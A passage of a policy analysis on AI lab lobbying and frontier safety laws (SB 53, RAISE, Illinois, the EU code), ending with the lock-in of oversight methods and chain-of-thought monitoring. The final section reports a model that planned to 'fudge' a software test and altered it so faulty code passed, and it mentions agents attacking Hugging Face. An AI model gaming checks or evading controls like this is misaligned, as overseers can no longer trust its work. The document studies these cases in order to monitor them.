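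Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on designating independent assessors and one on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. His support for the assessor bill is in some tension with his July warning about states and technical reviews. He still preferred a federal system but wrote that California could lead until there was one. Newsom signed two of the four bills in September.

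### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its own federal proposal eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. After a year of promoting transparency laws, the company said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. It wanted Congress to go beyond the state laws by adding regular reports on a developer's overall risks, outside evaluation and a way for the government to stop a dangerous release.

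The risk reports, due every six months, would cover models used inside the company as well as those on sale. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's best models would then publish a review, including whether it agreed with the report. Anthropic had published risk reports of its own, so this part is consistent with a lab steering rules toward its own practices. Anthropic had less to gain from the sections on evaluators. It warned that companies would seek out the least demanding evaluators, and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A lab that wanted a lenient evaluation would be unlikely to suggest this, because it would no longer choose its own evaluator.

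Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a law at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the framework, and then only on the subjects that law covered. It also said that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the June framework. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reviews the 37-page text, which had an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties and time limits. Although unfinished, the draft is unusually good evidence because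 it shows what a lab wrote when it drafted the law itself.

The draft would require outside evaluators to assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce but could certify their own qualifications. A lab could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

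To suspend the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington and make its own case that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If persuaded, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

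The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave laws on subjects such as child safety in place. Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak.

| Subject | Anthropic's June framework | The October draft |
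|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences, ratings and random assignment | Registration and self-certification |
| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency or a court | A court, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds for stopping it | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk above a fixed level of harm |
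| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly wider rule-making | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |

AI safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies, attacked the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted, much as Anthropic had in June, that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

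Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim did think the draft had good provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

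陈 (2026) raised a different objection in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, arguing that established companies could adapt most cheaply while latecomers would face extremely high entry costs. 陈 also acknowledged that the thresholds in the June framework excluded most start-ups and covered only about five companies, and did not estimate what entry would cost a sixth company.

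Parts of the draft, such as the duty to have a safety framework, follow Anthropic's practice, but state law already required frameworks. Anthropic used the draft mostly to limit what the federal government could do. The limits on the government's power to block would have protected every large developer, including OpenAI and Google. The draft is therefore an example of dilution, with some preemption of state laws, and gives little support to the idea that Anthropic was trying to make competitors adopt its methods.

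The company may have had defensible reasons for wanting those limits. Hashim described the draft as a firm's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. An administration could use the power to halt models to stop a disaster, but also to punish a company it disliked. A court is a reasonable safeguard against such abuse, but the risk of abuse doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

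### Anthropic's reply and its later proposals

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices. The draft did not contain everything the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a lab can shut a model down.

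Mowshowitz conceded less on blocking. Cimino compared the blocking procedure with emergency powers in workplace safety and wrote that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the company, so officials can act immediately and argue the case later. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo.

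Cimino correctly pointed out that Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds directly from California law, but this only partly defends the choice. California uses its threshold to define the risks that developers must plan for and report. The draft used similar numbers to decide when the government could intervene, and a threshold that works for planning may be too high for an emergency.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei addressed the subject again on 7 December. He said that he had not read the text, that some congressional offices had requested it, and that his team had exceeded the intended scope. A drafting mistake would explain why the bill was weaker than the June framework, even if nobody planned to weaken the law. The episode also shows how informal a lab's influence can be, since offices that needed help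 with a technical subject got legislative language by asking a company for it.

By then Amodei had proposed much stricter legislation. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that any federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. This reversed much of the October draft's approach to state laws.

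The request for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, is one of the clearest examples of steering in the record. Anthropic voluntarily committed to the practice in September and then started working with such evaluators. A White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry, and in November Amodei asked Congress to make them law. He was open about the general strategy of adopting a responsible practice first and then getting competitors to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This would be regulatory capture only if it harmed the public, for instance because embedded evaluators found fewer problems than cheaper outside testing.

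The speed limits are harder to classify because they would restrict Anthropic's own best models. Companies that were behind could catch up if the limits applied only at the frontier, but limits that slowed everyone equally would help the leader stay ahead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

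### Where the labs disagree

In Massachusetts, a state Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with the other two companies over the proposal. However, Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation.

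An audit checks whether a company followed its own framework and the law, while an evaluation like the one in the proposal examines how dangerous the company's models are. OpenAI has said it would prefer the federal government to require such technical assessments, and its blueprint suggests annual audits, so it may object to the type of review, its frequency or the state's role. Anthropic's June framework already asked for regular evaluation by outsiders, so a law requiring it would be less of a departure for Anthropic than for a lab that preferred audits.

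The labs also disagree about slowing down. Altman appeared on stage with Amodei in September, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace. According to 陈's article, Altman seemed to agree at first but then criticised companies that would act responsibly only if their competitors did.

Disagreements like these are strong evidence that the frontier labs don't lobby as a single bloc. They are weaker evidence that individual labs aren't steering the law toward their own practices, because labs that did so would disagree wherever their practices differed.

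The labs' lobbying budgets have grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though much of that concerned its social networks and other businesses. The totals don't show how much a company spent on any one bill or what it asked for, and they exclude state lobbying.

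Campaign spending is larger and goes to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Next Web reports that the fund pledged $5 million for Florida's 2026 governor's race. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Lawmakers considering a bill that OpenAI has endorsed may face campaign spending against them from its president, though his donations are his own and don't prove that the company's support for state laws is insincere.

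### Which requests fit steering

| Request | Did the lab already do it? | Result by early December 2026 | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: US licences and capability tests | It had begun such tests | Not enacted | Possible steering |
| OpenAI, from 2022: no automatic high-risk label in the EU | Does not apply | Separate duties for general-purpose models | Dilution |
| OpenAI, 2024: no SB 1047 | It had a safety framework | Vetoed | Blocking |
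| Anthropic, 2024: a narrower SB 1047 | It had a safety framework | Amended, then vetoed | Mostly dilution |
| OpenAI, 2025: EU or federal commitments count as compliance | Yes | No general pass in SB 53 | Steering and dilution |
| Anthropic, 2025: published frameworks and system cards | Yes | California enacted SB 53 | Steering |
| OpenAI, June 2026: a federal law based on state laws, which it would then override | Mostly | No federal law | Steering and blocking |
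| OpenAI, September 2026: compulsory monitoring | Yes | No federal law | Steering |
| OpenAI, September 2026: notice to organisations its models break into | In development | No federal law | None of the three |
| Anthropic, June 2026: independent evaluators that the government might assign | Only in part | No federal law | Steering at most in part |
| Anthropic, October 2026: court limits on blocking models | Does not apply | Revision promised | Dilution |
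| Anthropic, November 2026: embedded evaluators | Yes, since that autumn | No federal law | Steering |

The labs steered lawmakers most clearly when they asked for duties to publish, monitor and give outsiders access. They were more inclined to weaken or block proposals that would let a government stop a release or sue before any harm had occurred, or that would add requirements other jurisdictions did not have. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft each took both approaches, combining familiar duties with limits on what officials could do.

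Even the requests consistent with steering were broad. None asked lawmakers to require companies to train models with human feedback, run a particular dangerous-capability test, or read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's request on monitoring came closest, but it did not specify a method. The labs have asked legislatures to hold competitors to the same kinds of practices as their own, which is a weaker form of steering than requiring the same methods.

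## How closely the enacted rules match what the labs already did

Comparing the enacted rules with what the labs did beforehand shows where legislators followed existing practice and where they demanded more.

### California's SB 53

California legislators deliberately turned an existing industry practice into law with *California SB 53* (2025). In the bill's opening findings, they wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

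By the time Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published frameworks. The idea was not entirely the industry's own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs, but several of the other five did so after the pledge.

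A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a capability is dangerous, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and manages risks from models it uses internally. Legislators did not set any capability threshold or name any test.

The rule requiring a report when a model is released matches the labs' prior practice most closely. Developers can put the required information in a system card, a document the labs invented. But labs sometimes released models without one. In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The report is now due by the day of release for any model above the computing threshold.

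Incident reporting had less precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes published accounts of how people had misused their models, but chose what to disclose and when. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. If a model broke into another company's systems but injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would usually have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, and the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

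On whistleblowing, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. OpenAI published its rules on raising concerns in 2024, after an outcry over exit agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. Unlike these policies, which the companies can rewrite, the statute lets employees take a breach to court. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

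| Duty | Practice before the law | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | At least seven large developers did | A duty to follow it, a yearly review and fines |
| Report on each new model | Common, but sometimes late or missing | A deadline and a minimum content |
| Report serious incidents | Occasional, at the company's discretion | Fixed deadlines and a public authority to report to |
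| Protect whistleblowers | Company policies at Anthropic and OpenAI | Rights that employees can enforce in court |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Little public precedent | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Outside audit of compliance (Illinois only) | Anthropic had promised a similar review | A yearly audit with a published report |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee (New York and Illinois) | None | A condition of developing or operating a frontier model in the state |

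### What New York and Illinois require beyond it

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of its wording is identical to that of California's law, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. They must also tell the state who owns them, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is private.

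New York's new AI office, part of the state's financial regulator, can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. California's statute grants no comparable power. The New York office could later require labs to disclose much more than they now publish. It could also adopt one lab's reporting format as the model for every lab, which would shift the debate over whether labs steer the rules from the legislature to the office, where it would be less visible.

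Illinois departed furthest from existing practice. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

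The auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak one could pass. Even this provision had a precedent at one lab, since Anthropic promised in 2024 to commission roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it was keeping its main procedural commitments. The rules on conflicts of interest and publication still take some control away from the company under review.

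Illinois and California both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also credits Illinois with going beyond California on these points. California's statute also lets courts award legal fees to employees who win and puts a heavy burden of proof on the developer, while the Illinois act does neither. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

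### The safety chapter of the EU code

The EU's code of practice is much more detailed than the American statutes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, applies to models with systemic risk. In a statement included in the chapter, the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

The design resembles labs' own safety frameworks. A signatory defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it will need at each tier. It tests its models against the tiers and proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks had used this sequence since 2023.

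*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the 16 safety and security commitments in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. For most of the measures in these commitments, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages.

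This is good evidence that some companies had already addressed most of the code's subjects, but weaker evidence that they already did what the code would require. A company might write that it "works with external testers", which is relevant to a measure on outside evaluation, without giving those testers the time or access the measure requires. The researchers said that their comparison did not assess legal compliance, and they took no position on whether the measures were good. They also looked for precedents at any company, so a measure with precedents at five companies could still be new to a sixth. They compared the companies with a draft, which the drafters later revised.

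The final chapter goes beyond common practice mainly in what it makes companies show to outsiders.

| Subject | Closest earlier practice | What the final chapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published safety frameworks | Estimates of when a model will reach the next risk tier, and an unredacted copy for the EU's AI Office |
| Report on each model | System cards | A detailed case for why the risk is acceptable, random samples from the tests, and updates at least every six months for top models that have changed |
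| Outside evaluation | Selected testers before some releases | Outside evaluators unless an exception applies, plus free access for independent evaluators after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards |
| Serious incidents | Voluntary disclosure | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Management | Safety teams and committees | Named responsibility for risk at several levels, including the board or an equivalent body |

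The chapter also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Labs' frameworks already covered most of these, but OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, two months after the EU published the code. The company may have planned this anyway, but the timing means that a match found today could be the result of a lab following a rule.

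The drafters left signatories a lot of choice of oversight methods. They list 11 ways to monitor a model after release, from bug bounties to reading its hidden reasoning, and ask signatories to take the list into account. They also give eight examples of safeguards. One is to release a model in stages through the company's own servers, which suits closed developers, but no signatory has to choose it. Signatories can also replace a listed security measure with another that meets the same objective, much as an equivalence clause would allow.

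Signatories must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which gives leading labs influence without any lobbying. If an incumbent develops and publishes a better test for sabotage, its competitors may soon need something as good. That is desirable if the test catches more sabotage, but if it is merely more elaborate, other companies will do extra work only because the method comes from a famous lab.

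### Access to the drafters and changes between drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the groups that wrote the code. The chairs of the safety chapter say in their statement that drafting took nine months and involved "difficult trade-offs", with several rounds of feedback from model providers, civil society and independent experts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes a less equal process, based on interviews and leaked lobbying papers.

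The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and almost half of the companies reportedly invited were American. The other 350 or so participants could not attend these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled officials telling them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

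Google complained of the opposite problem, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can be outnumbered in a plenary and still have the chairs' full attention in a smaller meeting. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Separate workshops also made practical sense, because the drafters needed to know whether a measure would work inside a lab, and companies might not discuss unreleased models in front of hundreds of people.

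In their note to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the chairs wrote that they had mainly streamlined and clarified the text and added essential details. Critics saw larger changes. The second draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked for it to become optional, and the third draft moved it to a list of other risks for "potential consideration". The third draft also softened the copyright rules, replacing a duty to carry out due diligence on datasets bought from others with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.

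Fortune (2025) published a letter in which current and former EU lawmakers objected that the draft presented tests for discrimination and disinformation as entirely voluntary when the Act made them mandatory. The chairs had a legal argument for their approach, because they read the Act as limiting systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. The final version requires signatories to use a structured process to look for systemic risks beyond the fixed list, including risks to fundamental rights, but it does not put discrimination back on that list.

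The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to push back against the code, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. In June, with the text nearly finished, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. The same month, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about possible conflicts of interest. They had found that all three contractors helping the AI Office organise the drafting either had commercial ties to model providers or counted them as members. One contractor, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. The contractors summarised written comments for the drafters, which gave them some influence,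 although nobody has shown that they used it to favour a client.

The Commission wanted companies to sign, which gave the companies bargaining power. ASIS International quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, recommending the finished text to providers in July 2025: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs." According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and refused to sign even the softer final version.

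Signatories can keep influencing how officials apply the code through a taskforce they have set up to promote consistency, which the AI Office chairs. If the taskforce discussed what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation, established labs could describe their own procedures, but a developer that had not yet signed would have no say.

### A legal duty to follow one's own policy

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The state can fine a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, even if the law didn't require that commitment.

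Suppose a lab promises in its framework not to release a model that can find serious security holes unaided until outside experts have tried and failed to steal the model's weights. A test in March shows that a new model has this ability, but the experts cannot start before June. The lab can wait, release the model and risk a fine of up to $1 million in California, or change the framework to let its own staff do the security test. If it changes the framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not let the state reject the justification, and it does not specify whether the old promise still binds the lab until the new version is published.

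The lab would still have to cover all ten subjects in its framework and avoid making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Customers, journalists and employees would see the change. In the EU, a signatory would find it harder to weaken its framework, because the framework must remain at least state-of-the-art and the AI Office receives the unredacted version with a list of changes.

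This arrangement rewards cautious drafting, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test by a specific date. Anthropic responded to SB 53 by keeping two documents. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the legal requirements. Keeping the two apart lets a company try ambitious commitments without being fined when one proves unworkable, and it lets the company decide which of its promises the state can enforce.

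Anthropic's voluntary policy may not be fully separate from the framework SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor might argue that the voluntary policy qualifies too. Anthropic could also violate the ban on misleading statements if it falsely claimed to be following that policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its original promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It announced the change publicly, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. Even if the promise had been in Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework, the company could have removed it by publishing a new version with its reasons.

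That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capabilities as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposed another weakness, which is that a company that writes its own rule can claim to know best what the rule meant and can later clarify the text in its own favour. A regulator with the power to demand precise wording would reduce this problem.

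### Capture or sensible codification

Competition between labs is the main reason to want a law that keeps commitments from being "abandoned quietly later", as Anthropic put it. Careful testing takes time and money. If one lab skips it and releases its model a month earlier, the others come under pressure to do the same, even if they would all prefer that everyone test. A legal duty removes that pressure. The late and missing system cards of 2025 support this argument, as does Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Writing existing commitments into law also lets legislators require something they know is feasible.

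The opposing reading is that the labs wrote the rules in advance. They published frameworks, persuaded governments to treat them as best practice, and then supported laws that required little more. They get credit for accepting regulation while their competitors have to catch up. On this view, the clause that accepts system cards and the freedom to revise a framework are what one would expect from a law written to suit the companies it regulates.

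A close match is consistent with both readings, so we have to look at how the rules were made. The origins of SB 53 favour the more innocent explanation, though not decisively. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. These groups could have absorbed the labs' ideas about what a safety law should contain, which is the kind of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about most. But that could have happened without any lobbying by the labs, and the advocates had their own reasons to start with something companies had already accepted in principle.

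Changes between drafts are better evidence. The EU code's treatment of discrimination comes closest to a documented case, because Google and Microsoft made the same request in identical words and the text then changed as they wanted. However, the change lightened a duty for every provider, so it was dilution. Whether it was also capture depends partly on how well the EU's other rules deal with discrimination by AI systems.

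Later amendments to the Illinois bill clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, protected confidential information and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that some of these changes addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, an AI safety group and the state's emergency management agency. Clear qualifications make an audit more useful, and nobody has pointed to a clause that favours Anthropic's procedures over another lab's.

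The provisions that went furthest beyond what the labs already did are also hard to explain as steering by the labs. The labs gained no obvious advantage over one another from 72-hour deadlines, published audits or giving evaluators free access to models with few safeguards. Established labs could meet these duties more easily than newcomers, but they still had to do more than before.

New York's original bill shows what a stricter law might have looked like. According to the New York State Senate, it required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and to write safety protocols specific enough that a third party could readily check whether they had followed them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Legislators replaced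 much of this with California's wording, which gave companies nearly the same rules in both states and made a vague framework easier to defend. Like the final act, the original bill would have let labs choose their own tests, but it would have made their promises much easier to enforce.

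## Whether a required oversight method becomes hard to replace

Lock-in occurs when a method stays in use because switching has become hard, even when a better one exists. It affects how much a lab could gain from steering a standard toward its own practices, since the resulting advantage over competitors lasts only as long as the rule does. It also affects safety, because developers could spend years running a required check that no longer catches many problems.

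### The economics of lock-in

The best-known example of a standard that became hard to replace is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, because a typist who learned Dvorak would have struggled to find an office that used it.

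W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives a general model in which each adopter chooses the technology with the highest return at that moment, and each technology improves as more people use it. In one example, technology A gives the first adopter a return of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B's return starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten adoptions. Everyone chooses A, so B never gets the users it needs to improve. After a hundred adoptions, A's return is 20, whereas B's would have been 34 if the same hundred people had chosen it.

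*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed the keyboard story. They found serious flaws in the Navy experiments and evidence that August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout, was involved in them. In a government test in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak improved less than QWERTY typists who got the same extra practice. Arthur's real-world examples, such as the dominance of one type of nuclear reactor, are hard to test because nobody knows how the rejected designs would have developed.

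Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a much better technology exists, its owner can make money by helping people switch, for instance by paying for their retraining. This is a good reason to doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technology, but it is less convincing when the law favours one method, because a company selling a better monitoring tool can offer its customers discounts and free training but not a presumption of conformity.

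### How a legal standard makes switching expensive

A developer that has followed a standard for several years has log formats, trained staff and contracts that fit it, and switching to another method would mean paying to replace them. Its auditors have also learned to check one method. They may know how to judge whether reviewers sampled enough of a model's logs, for example, but not how to assess an automated alternative. The developer would have to teach them how the alternative works and persuade them to approve it.

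Following the written standard is also legally safer than trying something new, because of the presumption of conformity. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision, would be a natural place to test a new oversight method. But *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that taking part in a sandbox does not give a company a direct route to compliance, as applying the standards does.

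Changing a standard takes time. The European standard on quality management took effect 41 months after the Commission first asked for standards under the Act. A revision could be quicker, but someone first has to tell the standards committee, JTC 21, that the standard is inadequate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) predicts that none of the standards in the Commission's request will require providers to report systematic evidence of such inadequacy to the committee. Sandboxes could also produce this evidence, and the Act allows standards bodies to take part in them, but the paper considers this opportunity underused.

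Requiring one method may also hold back research on alternatives. A safety team with money for one project has a reason to improve the method that counts towards compliance, and companies that sell oversight tools will build for that method too. The alternatives then remain unproven, which makes a regulator less likely to accept them. This is close to Arthur's model, except that the law requires the early adopters to use the method.

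### A better method that goes unused

Suppose a standard requires a method that catches 70 of every 100 serious failures in a developer's model. An alternative catches 90 and is cheaper to run. Each missed failure costs the developer €50,000 in repairs and refunds, and other people €500,000.

If the developer switches, it loses the presumption of conformity. It has to spend €1 million showing that the alternative satisfies the law, and there is a 10% chance that the regulator disagrees. A rejection would cost €40 million in fines and lost sales, so the expected loss is €4 million. The developer releases one model a year and has to make a new case for each.

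| Yearly cost | Required method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Running the method | €3 million | €2 million |
| Missed failures, to the developer | €1.5 million | €0.5 million |
| Proving compliance | 0 | €1 million |
| Expected cost of rejection | 0 | €4 million |
| Developer's total | €4.5 million | €7.5 million |
| Missed failures, to other people | €15 million | €5 million |

The developer keeps the required method, although the alternative would save other people €10 million a year. It would switch only if the chance of rejection fell below 2.5%. It also has a reason to wait for a competitor to switch first, since a successful switch would show everyone what the regulator accepts.

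These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two changes to the law that would help. If one approval lasted three years, the developer would switch, because it would save €6 million over that time, more than the €5 million for the case and the risk of rejection. It would also switch if the regulator gave a binding answer before the developer relied on the new method, because a rejection would then cost only the €1 million spent on the application.

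### Why readable reasoning suits today's models

Inspecting a model's readable reasoning is a good test case for these worries, because it works well now but may not keep working. A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time and can do only limited computation for each fragment. On a hard problem, it does better if it writes down intermediate results and builds on them, as a person does in long division. Its plans therefore tend to appear in text that a monitor can read. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a model that wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass.

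*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, co-wrote the paper. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for AISI, judges the reasoning text the most informative signal for monitoring. OpenAI has said that its own reasoning monitor, if it had been running, would probably have caught its agents' 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

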